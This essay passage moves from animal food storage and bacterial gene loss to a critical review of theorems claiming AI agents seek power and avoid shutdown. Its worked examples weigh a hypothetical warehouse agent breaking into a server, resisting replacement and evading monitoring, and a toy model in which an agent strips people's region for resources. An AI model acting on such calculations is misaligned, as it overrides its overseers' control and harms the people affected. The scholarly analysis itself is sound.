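Storing a resource is most useful where its supply varies. A squirrel that finds enough food every day gains little from burying more, while one that faces a winter without food may die without a store. Storage also gives animals a reason to compete for food they don't yet need. When nuts keep for months, a squirrel has reason to take more than it can eat now, because a rival may store any it leaves. It would have no such reason if nuts rotted within a day.

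Storing food or fat has its own drawbacks. Rivals steal buried nuts, and a small bird that carries a lot of fat is heavier when it has to escape a hawk. We should therefore expect the largest stores where food keeps well, the supply fails predictably, and the owner can protect what it has saved. This prediction follows from the benefits and drawbacks of storing, but a proper test would have to vary how long food keeps without changing the amount available.

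### When something else supplies the need

Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans and other apes, guinea pigs and many bats cannot. Their lineages lost the ability separately. These animals get enough from their food, so the loss seldom harms them. Bacteria have repeatedly evolved similar dependence on their surroundings, sometimes to a much greater degree.

Aphids feed on plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids they need. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside their cells, makes these amino acids, and in return the aphid supplies most of what the bacterium needs. *Inside Out* explains why bacteria like these lose genes. As long as the host supplies a nutrient, the bacterium doesn't need its own genes for making it, so mutations that destroy those genes do little harm and can spread by chance. This is especially likely because mothers pass only small populations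 of bacteria on to their young. The bacteria are also too isolated to regain the lost genes from other bacteria.

The genes that disappear are sometimes those for making something the surroundings already supply. In one aphid species, *Buchnera* has lost its genes for making ornithine, a compound used to make the amino acid arginine. Arginine makes up a quarter of the free amino acids in the sap of one of this aphid's food plants. *Sequence Conservation and Functional Constraint on Intergenic Spacers in Reduced Genomes* suggests that this rich diet made the genes unnecessary, although an aphid enzyme may have taken over their function.

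*Buchnera* is a single lineage, so losses that all its strains share count only once. *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* (Michalik, Franco and colleagues, 2026) describes a better case of convergence. Planthoppers, which also feed on sap, have carried a bacterium called *Vidania* for about 263 million years. In two planthopper lineages that separated near the start of that period, its genome has independently shrunk to about a third of its original size. The two genomes, at 50,000 and 52,000 base pairs, are the smallest known in bacteria. Even in a nutrient-rich medium, the smallest engineered genome that can sustain a bacterium on its own has 531,000.

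Both strains of *Vidania* have kept the genes for making just one amino acid, phenylalanine, which insects use to harden their outer covering. Both insects have acquired other bacteria with nearly complete sets of genes for making amino acids, and the young of one insect probably feed on fungi, as they do in the rest of its family. These new sources may therefore have made most of the nutrients from *Vidania* unnecessary. But this evidence is comparative, and Michalik and colleagues cannot tell whether the new sources came before the gene losses. In several other planthoppers, they found no replacement for many of the missing genes. The two strains also started with much the same genes, which helps explain why they ended up so alike.

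Gene loss inside an insect does not show that dependence benefits the bacterium. When researchers repeatedly reduced populations of *Salmonella* to a single cell, the bacteria lost a great deal of DNA, and the losses often harmed them. Insects whose bacteria stop supplying essential nutrients leave fewer offspring, which limits how far gene loss can go.

In the open ocean, selection can directly favour dependence on other microbes. Sunlight produces hydrogen peroxide in seawater, and in sterile seawater the peroxide can reach a level that kills *Prochlorococcus* within hours. Most of its close relatives have a gene for catalase-peroxidase, an enzyme that breaks peroxide down, but *Prochlorococcus* has lost it. It survives because other microbes remove the peroxide. Peroxide passes through cell membranes about as easily as water, so a microbe that clears it from its own cell also lowers the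 level outside.

Morris, Lenski and Zinser predict that organisms will stop performing a task that uses up resources if others do it and cannot keep the benefit to themselves. They named their hypothesis after the queen of spades in the card game Hearts, which players try to avoid but somebody must take. *Prochlorococcus* saves about 0.2 per cent of its iron by not making an iron-rich protective enzyme. If iron limits growth and the neighbours provide full protection, a mutant without the gene for the enzyme grows about 0.2 per cent faster. Morris and colleagues calculate that, at one division a day, its descendants would make up 99 per cent of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in less than 125 years.

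The mutant spreads only if its saving exceeds the cost of incomplete protection. In the simplest version of their model, this cost is

1 − (protection received / protection needed for full growth)

If the neighbours provide 99.9 per cent of the protection the mutant needs, its loss is 0.1 per cent and it spreads. It doesn't spread if they provide only 99 per cent, because the loss is then 1 per cent, five times the saving. So even a tiny saving can lead to dependence, but only where neighbours provide almost all the protection.

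If dependent cells replace too many of the microbes that remove peroxide, the peroxide level rises until losing the gene is no longer an advantage. *Coexistence of evolving bacteria stabilized by a shared Black Queen function* (Morris, Papoulis and Lenski, 2014) reports an experiment in which *E. coli* cells that removed peroxide coexisted for at least 1,200 generations with cells that depended on them, in three separate populations.

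*Pelagibacter* lacks catalase too, and it has also lost the ability to use sulphate, which most bacteria like it can use. It gets its sulphur from compounds that algae and other phytoplankton release. But neighbours do not supply every nutrient so freely. Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026), in *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, placed *E. coli* mutants that could not make a particular amino acid among normal cells and measured how fast individual cells grew. With the amino acid added to the liquid, the mutants grew faster than the normal cells (0.90 per hour compared with 0.84). When the mutants had to live on what their neighbours leaked, they grew at only 0.23 per hour, compared with 0.70 for the normal cells.

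They grew even more slowly next to other mutants, which drew on the same small supply. Each 10 per cent increase in the share of mutants nearby was associated with 7 to 12 per cent slower growth, depending on the amino acid. Amino acids, unlike peroxide, mostly cannot cross a cell membrane without transport proteins, so normal cells lose very little to their neighbours.

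## What the power-seeking theorems assume about the environment

How much an organism gathers, and how hard it works to stay alive, depends on its competitors, its food supply and how long it can expect to live. Arguments about AI agents are often more general. Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with most goals would avoid shutdown or collect resources. Their theorems may or may not describe future AI systems, but their premises are explicit, and several concern the agent's environment. We can change these premises one at a time and see how the conclusion changes, which is harder to do in field biology.

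### A model of repeated choice

Most of the theorems use a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes one choice after another. The model lists the states that the world can be in. For the warehouse agent, these might include "running, count unfinished", "running, count finished" and "off". In each state, the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state either with certainty or with fixed probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state. Each state also has a reward, a number for how good that state is for the agent's goal.

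The agent collects the reward of every state it passes through, but later rewards count for less. A reward one step away is multiplied by the discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, a reward two steps away is multiplied by γ², and so on. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 2 if γ is 0.5, and to 100 if γ is 0.99. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy yields the largest total that the environment allows.

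Researchers normally choose a reward function, which gives each state its reward, and then look for the optimal policy. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019; final version 2021) instead kept the states and actions fixed, varied the rewards, and asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions. (The lead author is the computer scientist Alexander Turner, not the Turner of the biofilm experiment.) The theorems therefore cover a very wide range of goals, but each application concerns one environment.

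### Power as average ability

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward an agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. E is the average over many reward functions. The total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the fraction at the front converts it to a typical reward per step.

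Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three states to choose from, it has 3/4. Power also depends on how the agent can move between states. If it can stay in one of two states but must return right after visiting the other, its power is about 0.58 when γ is near 1.

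Power in this sense also depends on which goals we average over and which places the model includes. If we average only over goals that value being off, "off" is the most powerful state. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) points out that such models usually leave out the agent's choice of where to operate. In a model that contains only the Earth, an agent can gain power only by gaining control on Earth.

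Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can always get from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. When γ is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, so an agent loses very little power by being switched off if the staff always restart it one step later with its goal unchanged. In the theorems about shutdown, however, "off" is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

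### What "most" goals means

Turner and colleagues take any one reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They do this because there are infinitely many reward functions, so they can't just count those that favour an action.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified version of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest reward in two of them and a piece of fruit does in the other four, so most of the assignments favour staying alive.

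The formal definition is weaker than the word "most" suggests. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if, for every reward function, at least as many arrangements favour the first as favour the second, so a tie is enough. The definition also gives every arrangement equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be much more likely to specify some arrangements than others.

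The result also depends on whether every arrangement of rewards is a possible goal, which Turner and Tadepalli make an explicit condition of their later theorems. If a developer could only produce agents that dislike running after six o'clock, swapping the rewards for "off at seven" and "running at seven" would give a goal that no agent could have. The count would have to exclude that goal.

### When one set of options contains another

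Suppose an agent has to enter one of two rooms and can never come back. Each room has two spots, and the agent can move back and forth between them. In the left room it can stay in only one of the spots, but in the right room it can stay in either. Whatever the agent can do on the left, it can also do in the matching spots on the right. In the terms of the theorem, the options on the right contain a relabelled copy of the options on the left.

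The proof takes any reward function that makes left the better choice and swaps the rewards of the matching spots. Some plan on the right then earns the total that the best plan on the left earned before, so right is now the better choice. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so each one that favours left has its own partner that favours right. At least as many reward functions therefore favour right as favour left. This holds for any γ, provided the agent can reach each room only through this one choice.

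Such exact copies are uncommon, and Turner and colleagues call the requirement hard to satisfy. Their main theorem requires less because it concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. What happens on the way does not affect this average, so only the places where the agent can end up need to match. These agents therefore tend not to end up in any one particular state if they could stay in others. A robot may stop in the middle of a room for a while, but for most goals it will not stay there for ever. Being switched off is a terminal state, which the robot cannot leave, so an agent that tends not to end up off has to avoid being switched off at all.

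### One off state against three others

The share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown depends on the environment. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown and stay off forever, or go through a corridor and choose one of three rooms, where it can stay forever. Each of the five states has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. If the discount factor γ is very close to 1, the corridor's reward hardly matters, and the agent goes wherever it will find the highest reward for the rest of time. The off state and the three rooms are equally likely to have that reward, so avoiding shutdown is best for three goals in four.

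Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this ratio. If one set of outcomes contains n separate copies of another set, at least n times as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. With 1,000 rooms, shutdown would be best for only about one goal in 1,000. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), summarises the result as a stronger tendency to seek power where more power is at stake.

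The ratio changes if the agent is less patient. Shutdown earns its reward at every step, while the other route earns the corridor's reward once and the best room's reward from then on. With random rewards between 0 and 1, shutdown is best for a share of goals equal to

1/2 − γ/4

Shutdown is best for 1/4 of goals when γ is near 1, 3/8 when γ is 0.5, and half when γ is 0. At γ = 0, the agent compares only the off state with the corridor because it doesn't look far enough ahead to consider the three rooms. Turner and colleagues find the same kind of tie in their example. Impatience removes the tendency that the theorem describes, but it doesn't create a tendency towards shutdown, since the other half of the goals still favour the corridor.

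The tendency also disappears if the agent can finish its goal at once. Suppose the warehouse agent wants only to file today's stock count, can do so in the next step, and knows that nobody will undo it. Every later state then has the same reward, whether the agent is on or off, so shutdown ties with every other option. Rearranging equal rewards changes nothing, so no rearrangement of this goal favors staying on. The theorem still holds because it allows ties. The tie depends on the agent being certain, which the model guarantees by always letting it see which state it is in. An agent that could not tell whether the count had arrived might have reason to stay on and check, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips.

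In other environments, neither set of options contains a copy of the other. Suppose an agent that avoids shutdown must alternate for ever between a day shift and a night shift. Its average reward is then midway between the rewards of the two shifts. If one of the three states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, shutdown is best in one arrangement out of three. If two of the states have a reward of 1, shutdown is best in two out of three, because in those two arrangements one shift is worth 0 and the average from alternating is only a half. Whether shutdown is usually best therefore depends on the goal we start from, and we can't use the theorem to predict the choice. Chance events can have the same effect if they make the agent's moves fail more often in one branch than in the other. The two branches then no longer match exactly, and Turner and colleagues leave branches that are almost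 alike to future work.

Most goals may not favour going to a state even when it clearly offers more than the alternative. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. Every lasting outcome available from the lower-power state is also available from the higher-power one. Yet going to the lower-power state is optimal for two-thirds of goals, because the higher-power state is a detour for them. The main theorem avoids this problem only where the agent chooses between branches that lead to entirely separate outcomes.

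### Dreamland

In the corridor example, the agent had one way to be off and three ways to be on. Suppose shutdown instead leads to ten harmless states, and the agent can move among them and stay in any of them but can never leave the group. There are now 13 states where it could stay forever, and for 10 goals in 13, the state with the highest reward is one of these ten. Shutting down is now the best choice for most goals, although the agent's patience and the range of goals haven't changed.

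The philosopher David Thorstad calls such a group of states Dreamland in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The agent might only count sheep there, but if Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of the agent's other options, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive answers. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could easily remove the danger by giving every agent a Dreamland and teaching it how to get there. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply. But if ten states can count as roughly one, the number of states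 in the model was never good evidence about what agents would do, and shutdown looked unattractive because of that number.

A defender can answer that we should count only the differences agents care about. On this view, ten states that differ only in the number of sheep are a single option, and shutdown is again best for one goal in four. This is reasonable, but we have to count the other states the same way. If the three rooms are alike in every way that matters to the agent, they also become a single option, and shutdown is best for one goal in two. To choose between these answers, we have to judge which differences matter to the agent's possible goals, because the Markov decision process doesn't contain that information.

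That judgement will often favour staying on, because a running agent can move stock, write reports or place orders, and many goals depend on which of these it does. But the world also goes on after a shutdown. The staff may finish the count themselves, a replacement may continue from the agent's notes, or nobody may do anything. If a state describes the whole warehouse and not only the agent, there are many off states, and the agent can choose among some of them by what it does before six o'clock. Even if agents tend not to end up in one particular state, it doesn't follow that they avoid all the off states together. To conclude that they do, we would have to show that an agent can reach a larger set of outcomes by staying on. This is plausible in many environments, but less so where the agent's successor can do everything the agent can.

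Thorstad's first answer is also harder to accept than it looks, because in his model nothing can end Dreamland once the agent is inside. If the staff could cut Dreamland's power, an agent that valued one of Dreamland's states would have a reason to stop them. Dreamland therefore seems to be a solution only if people are willing to keep it running.

Thorstad's other main objection is that counting the possible arrangements of rewards does not show how likely each one is. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in principle have had these values reversed, but it does not follow that this could easily have happened. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of bad arrangements without making the person more dangerous. Similarly, most rearrangements of an agent's rewards may favour avoiding shutdown even if its training makes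 such rewards unlikely. Turner and colleagues accept part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives.

### A universe of regions

Turner and colleagues' theorems are mainly about shutdown, and their model doesn't represent resources separately. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had earlier built a model centered on resources, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent chooses an action in each region. Some actions require resources, and some produce them. The agent keeps its resources in a common pool, so it can use what it gained in one region for actions in another. It assigns a value to the final state of each region and always follows the strategy that gives the highest total.

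They call a plan for a region a cheap lunch if it never leaves the agent with fewer resources than it put in and at some point gives it new ones. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make but later return more. The first theorem concerns regions whose state doesn't affect the agent's score. If the resources for a cheap lunch in such a region are unused, carrying out the plan doesn't lower the score, so at least one optimal strategy takes something from the region. The second theorem says that if the extra resources allow the agent to achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes something from the region. The third extends this to regions the agent cares about, provided it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

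They illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of places marked 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns that place into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or back. Its score is the number of 1s, with some regions weighted more than others.

Suppose there are two regions with three places each. The agent's own region contains three 0s, and each one it changes to a 1 earns a point. People live in the other region, which has a weight of zero, so nothing there affects the agent's score. If the agent leaves that region alone, it has to burn one of its own places for the energy to change another, and it ends with one point. If it burns all three places in the people's region, it has enough energy to change all its own 0s to 1s and scores three. The best strategy therefore destroys everything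 in the people's region, even though the agent is indifferent to what happens there.

If the people's region has a positive weight, the agent still interferes with it, setting the places there to 1 or burning them and leaving at most one 0, whatever the inhabitants would prefer. Thorstad replies that the designers presumably choose the weights and could make this one large. Resources would then flow into the region from elsewhere. That would prevent the agent from stripping the region, but it would help the people only if they also wanted 1s.

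The conclusion depends mostly on the premise that taking resources yields at least as much as it uses up. Suppose the people defend their region, so that the agent uses up two units of energy for every unit it gains there. The best strategy is then to leave the region untouched, although the agent cares as little about the people as before.

Other rules in the model make cheap lunches easier to find than they might be in reality. Extra resources can only add to what the agent can do, and unused resources never spoil or need guarding. The agent is also as patient as one with γ = 1, because only the final state counts and it loses nothing by gathering for a long time. Animals that store food seldom have these advantages.

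The way the model represents other agents matters even more. It treats them as part of a region, and what happens in a region depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there, which the agent can predict. People in one region can destroy resources that the agent sends there, but they can't affect what it keeps elsewhere, stop trading with it in another region or ally with people who live there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model covers several agents only insofar as the agent can predict the results of its actions in regions that contain others, and they list equally powerful rivals as a subject for further work. In the plant game described earlier, by contrast, the neighbour can also grow tall.

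They recognise that the agent's behaviour depends on its strength relative to people. In their model, the agent trades with people for as long as it gains more by trading than by force. They think it reasonable to expect cooperation as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. If it became strong enough to rearrange the Earth and nobody could stop it, they expect it would do so unless its goals gave it a reason not to.

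They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter, and they argue from this that the Earth would be worth stripping. The estimates are good evidence that the Earth has resources to take, but the theorem requires an agent to gain more resources than it uses in taking them. An agent with capable opponents may use the most resources on overcoming their resistance.

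### Premises and conjectures

Turner and colleagues end their paper by conjecturing that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". None of their theorems proves this. The theorems concern Markov decision processes, which have only one decision-maker. If the environment includes staff, their behaviour is part of the fixed transition probabilities, which stay the same whatever the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to take it from others.

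Thorstad thinks the argument from the theorems to human disempowerment fails at this step. Keeping options open might require taking control from people, but that needs a separate argument. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who suggests that disempowering people could even reduce options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

Turner and colleagues' proof about shutdown rests on several premises about the environment. Shutdown is permanent and leads to a single state. The agent can avoid shutdown, and there are at least two other states where it could end up and stay. It always knows which state it is in. The other premises are about the agent and its goals. It acts optimally, gives full weight to the distant future, and its rewards could have been arranged across states in any other way. Turner and colleagues warn that many real tasks hide part of the state and that trained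 systems are rarely optimal.

They also show that an option may be of little use to an agent that does not know how to reach it. In one example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions, and only two of them lead to two of the outcomes. By the formal definition, these outcomes increase the agent's power, but an agent that explores at random would almost certainly never find them. Similarly, there is a policy under which any of us buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that this gives us the power to win.

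Unlike Turner and colleagues, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that their agent takes resources from regions where others may live. But their proof assumes that taking resources leaves the agent better off overall and that nobody can respond outside the region it takes them from. Whether these assumptions hold on Earth is an empirical question. The answer probably depends a good deal on how much power an agent can gain. Christian Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that results of this kind predict behaviour better where agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

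## From useful to pursued: costs, alternatives and the agent's dispositions

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines. The first is that resources, technology and so on would be valuable to an agent if it had them. The second is that it will probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom infers the second from the first, but the inference fails because pursuing something takes effort, may not succeed, and keeps the agent from doing something else. Gallow gives the example of a billion dollars, which, like near-absolute power, would be useful for almost any goal. Very few people try to become billionaires, because trying would take up most of their time and would probably fail anyway.

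Gallow also describes an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the agent. Whether resources are useful depends on the route as well as the goal. If there were a toll bridge on the way, the agent would have reason to get some money first, but only enough for the toll.

Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources at so little cost that it would take them anyway. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about its desires. This is only partly convincing, because how long it takes to get a resource depends on the agent's abilities and surroundings, and a delay is bad for almost any goal with a deadline.

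Thorstad makes the same division and adds a much stronger claim. His first claim, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for many goals and in many situations. His second, Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things. The stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

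Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Very few people want to control the world, partly, he thinks, because most of us find the prospect unappealing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to survival, which may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole. If the warehouse agent wants both to get orders out and to do as the staff ask, staying on after they try to switch it off helps with the first goal but not the second.

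### What random desires would favour

Gallow tests the claim about pursuit by assuming that we know nothing about an agent's desires. He assigns a random value to every complete way the world could go. No world is likely to be better than another, values above and below the average are equally likely, and each world's value is independent of the others. The agent then chooses the act with the highest expected value. For any two acts in a single decision, its desires are equally likely to favour either one.

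With three or more acts, the agent can be more likely to choose some than others. If we assume that the values follow a bell curve, it tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, while each of two others could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes. The average of four random values is usually closer to the middle than a single value is, so the act with the certain outcome is more often the best of the three (and also more often the worst). The agent chooses it about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. Gallow proves that with three acts, each has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50 per cent chance.

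He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. Becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, since the agent can't know in advance what it will later decide.

The agent also tends to prefer acts that give it more choices later. Suppose it can take one of five prizes, which come up on different days, and taking one ends the game. The first day's prize has only a one-in-five chance of being its favourite, so it waits four times out of five. For a similar reason, the agent usually keeps its present desires. If it keeps them, it can choose between two outcomes, and if it changes them, it will certainly choose a third. When the values are random, the better of the first two outcomes beats the third two times out of three.

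*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the general claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, arguing that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. Gallow's calculation avoids some of this objection because it concerns what the agent prefers before its desires change. He also allows for exceptions. One is an agent that wants to press the left-hand button as often as possible, when pressing it would replace that desire and pressing the right-hand button would preserve it. The desire can then be a poor guide to whether the agent should keep it.

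A preference for having later choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is much more likely to play, because only playing can lead to further choices. This environment is unusual, since staying safe normally leaves an agent with more choices. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent could face, so to apply his results about sequences of choices, we have to say which decisions the agent is likely to face.

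In the comments on a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a reader argued that most agents with random desires would begin by improving their technology or gathering resources, because this would give them more control later. Gallow replied that more plans may begin this way, which favours them, but that these plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He did not know which effect would be stronger. The reader then objected that comparing two complete plans can hide what most agents would do first, because a given plan that starts by improving technology may be no more likely than not to beat a given plan that doesn't, even if the best plan nearly always starts that way. To remove both of Gallow's effects, the reader proposed an environment in which everything is predictable and better technology does not change the number of available actions.

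The outcome in such an environment depends on how the agent's desires are related. Suppose an agent can set a dial that runs from 0 to 100. With a weak tool, it can reach every whole number from 40 to 60. With a strong tool, it can reach 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 100. Each tool offers 21 settings. If each combination of tool and setting has an independent random value, as Gallow assumes, the agent is equally likely to pick either tool. But if it wants the dial as close as possible to a target that could be anywhere on the scale, the strong tool is better for three-quarters of the targets, because most of them are outside the weak tool's range.

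Several commenters objected to the assumption of independence because an agent that likes one world will usually like very similar worlds too. They seem right about most goals that people would give a system. But then the argument that agents tend to acquire better tools relies partly on the structure of their goals, and no longer assumes complete ignorance about them.

### When agents can rank their options by power

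Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* without assuming that desires are independent. He compares two positions by the probabilities an agent could give to the possible outcomes from each. If one position allows everything the other does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Money, energy and computing power could extend an agent's abilities in this way, but only if they help with every possible aim, which Tarsney regards as an idealisation.

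He makes a similar argument about survival. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, which should give it roughly the prospects it would have had if destroyed, so survival takes no options away. This is also an idealisation. If the warehouse staff will only bring in a better system once the old one is off, an agent that stays on and does nothing cannot get the result it would get by shutting down.

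Most real choices involve gaining some abilities and giving up others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the other three with a chance of one-sixth each.

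An agent that would be happy with anything except a single disaster prefers to rule out the disaster, because the other position gives it only a five-in-six chance of a good result. An agent that wants just one of the outcomes prefers a one-in-two chance of getting it to a one-in-three chance. Neither position gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

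The difficulty nearly disappears if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent's goal, no position is better. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, unless the agent already has very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many powerful agents, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky and may rule out a quiet life. In that world, we may be able to predict fairly little about behaviour from the convergence of goals on power.

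This makes the prediction depend largely on the environment. The same agent could have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power where defences are weak and there are no rivals, and almost none where others can resist. Its abilities matter too, but only relative to the defences and rivals it faces.

An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with whatever another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Once they want different toppings and stop giving way, one person's power limits another's. So whether a power-seeking agent has reason to disempower people depends partly on what those people want and how they respond.

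### A simple inequality

We can put the main considerations into an inequality. An attempt to acquire something pays if

p × G > C + E

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and G is how far success would improve the prospects of the agent's goal. C is the direct cost, and E is the expected penalty, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size.

Suppose the warehouse agent's only goal is to get Friday's orders out on time, and it has a 70 per cent chance of doing so. It could try to break into a second server for more computing power. The attempt has a 50 per cent chance of working, and success would raise the agent's chance of meeting its goal by 20 percentage points. The time the attempt takes lowers that chance by 2 points. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the staff notice and restrict the agent, which would lower it by 40 points. The expected gain is 10 points and the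 expected loss is 6 (2 from the lost time and 4 from the risk of being restricted), so the attempt raises the agent's chance of success to 74 per cent. The other rows of the table each change one number.

| Change | Expected gain | Cost plus expected penalty | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Chance of success falls to 20% | 4 | 6 | No |
| Gain from success falls to 8 points | 4 | 6 | No |
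| Direct cost rises to 8 points | 10 | 12 | No |
| Chance of a penalty rises to 30% | 10 | 14 | No |
| Penalty rises to 70 points | 10 | 9 | Yes |

The last row shows a limit on punishment. This agent cares only about the orders, so the worst the staff can do is make them fail, which takes away its 70 points. If the staff notice only one attempt in ten, even that penalty is too small to deter the agent, but better monitoring would deter it.

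The gain from power is also limited by the agent's existing chance of success. An agent with a 95 per cent chance can gain at most 5 percentage points, however much power it gets. If its goal is so ambitious that it has only a 5 per cent chance, near-absolute power could add up to 95 points. Very large gains therefore require both a hard goal and an environment in which the agent could gain enough power to achieve it.

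Trying to break into the server can improve the agent's prospects and still not be its best option. Suppose the agent could ask for access instead. The staff would agree 80 per cent of the time, and the time spent asking would lower its prospects by 1 point. Asking would therefore raise the agent's prospects by 15 points on average (0.8 × 20 − 1), while breaking in would raise them by only 4. If the staff refuse, breaking in may still add 4 points, unless the request has made the staff more watchful.

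All these numbers must be the agent's own estimates, because it acts on what it expects. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which concerns AI takeover attempts, assumes that the system sees a realistic chance of success and judges its chances reasonably well. An agent that wrongly thinks a server is unguarded might try to break in where a better-informed one would not.

For survival, G is how much more likely the goal is to be achieved if the agent stays than if a replacement takes over. Suppose the staff plan to replace the agent on Wednesday. The orders have a 90 per cent chance of going out on time if it stays and an 85 per cent chance with its replacement, so G is 5 points. If an attempt to stay on has a 50 per cent chance of working, the expected gain is 2.5 points, which is less than a cost and expected penalty totalling 6 points.

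If there is no replacement and the orders have only a 10 per cent chance of success without the agent, G is 80 points and the expected gain is 40, so the attempt is easily worthwhile. If there is a replacement and it is better than the agent, G is negative, and the agent has reason to help with the handover. Plants that breed once and die are somewhat similar, since selection favours their survival only as far as it adds to the offspring they leave.

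An agent with a good successor also has more to lose by resisting shutdown. The threat of shutdown can't deter an agent that is about to be shut down anyway, but the staff could respond to resistance by throwing away its notes and unfinished work. If this ruined the successor's chances, the goal would lose 85 points, compared with at most 10 if there were no successor.

But these examples assume that the successor has the same goal. If the staff replace an agent because they discover that its goal is wrong, the successor will presumably not pursue that goal. The goal is then very unlikely to be achieved after the shutdown, so G is large again. Reliable succession therefore helps least when an agent has the wrong goal, which is when people most need to be able to switch it off.

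Deterrence has a related weakness, which is that it can fail when the agent's situation changes. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* quotes a passage in which Bostrom allows that people might arrange a situation where an agent does best by acting morally or promoting human welfare. He warns that if the agent later expected to do better by destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Similarly, in the table, if monitoring becomes worse and the chance of a penalty drops from 30 per cent to 10, breaking in becomes worthwhile even though the agent hasn't changed.

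An agent may not resist shutdown even when resisting would benefit it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the value of continuing with the value of accepting an interruption, including the downsides and other consequences of each. It adds that a system that prefers to continue will resist only if it is also disposed to act on that preference and has actions available that can affect the shutdown.

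### Plans and the agent that chooses them

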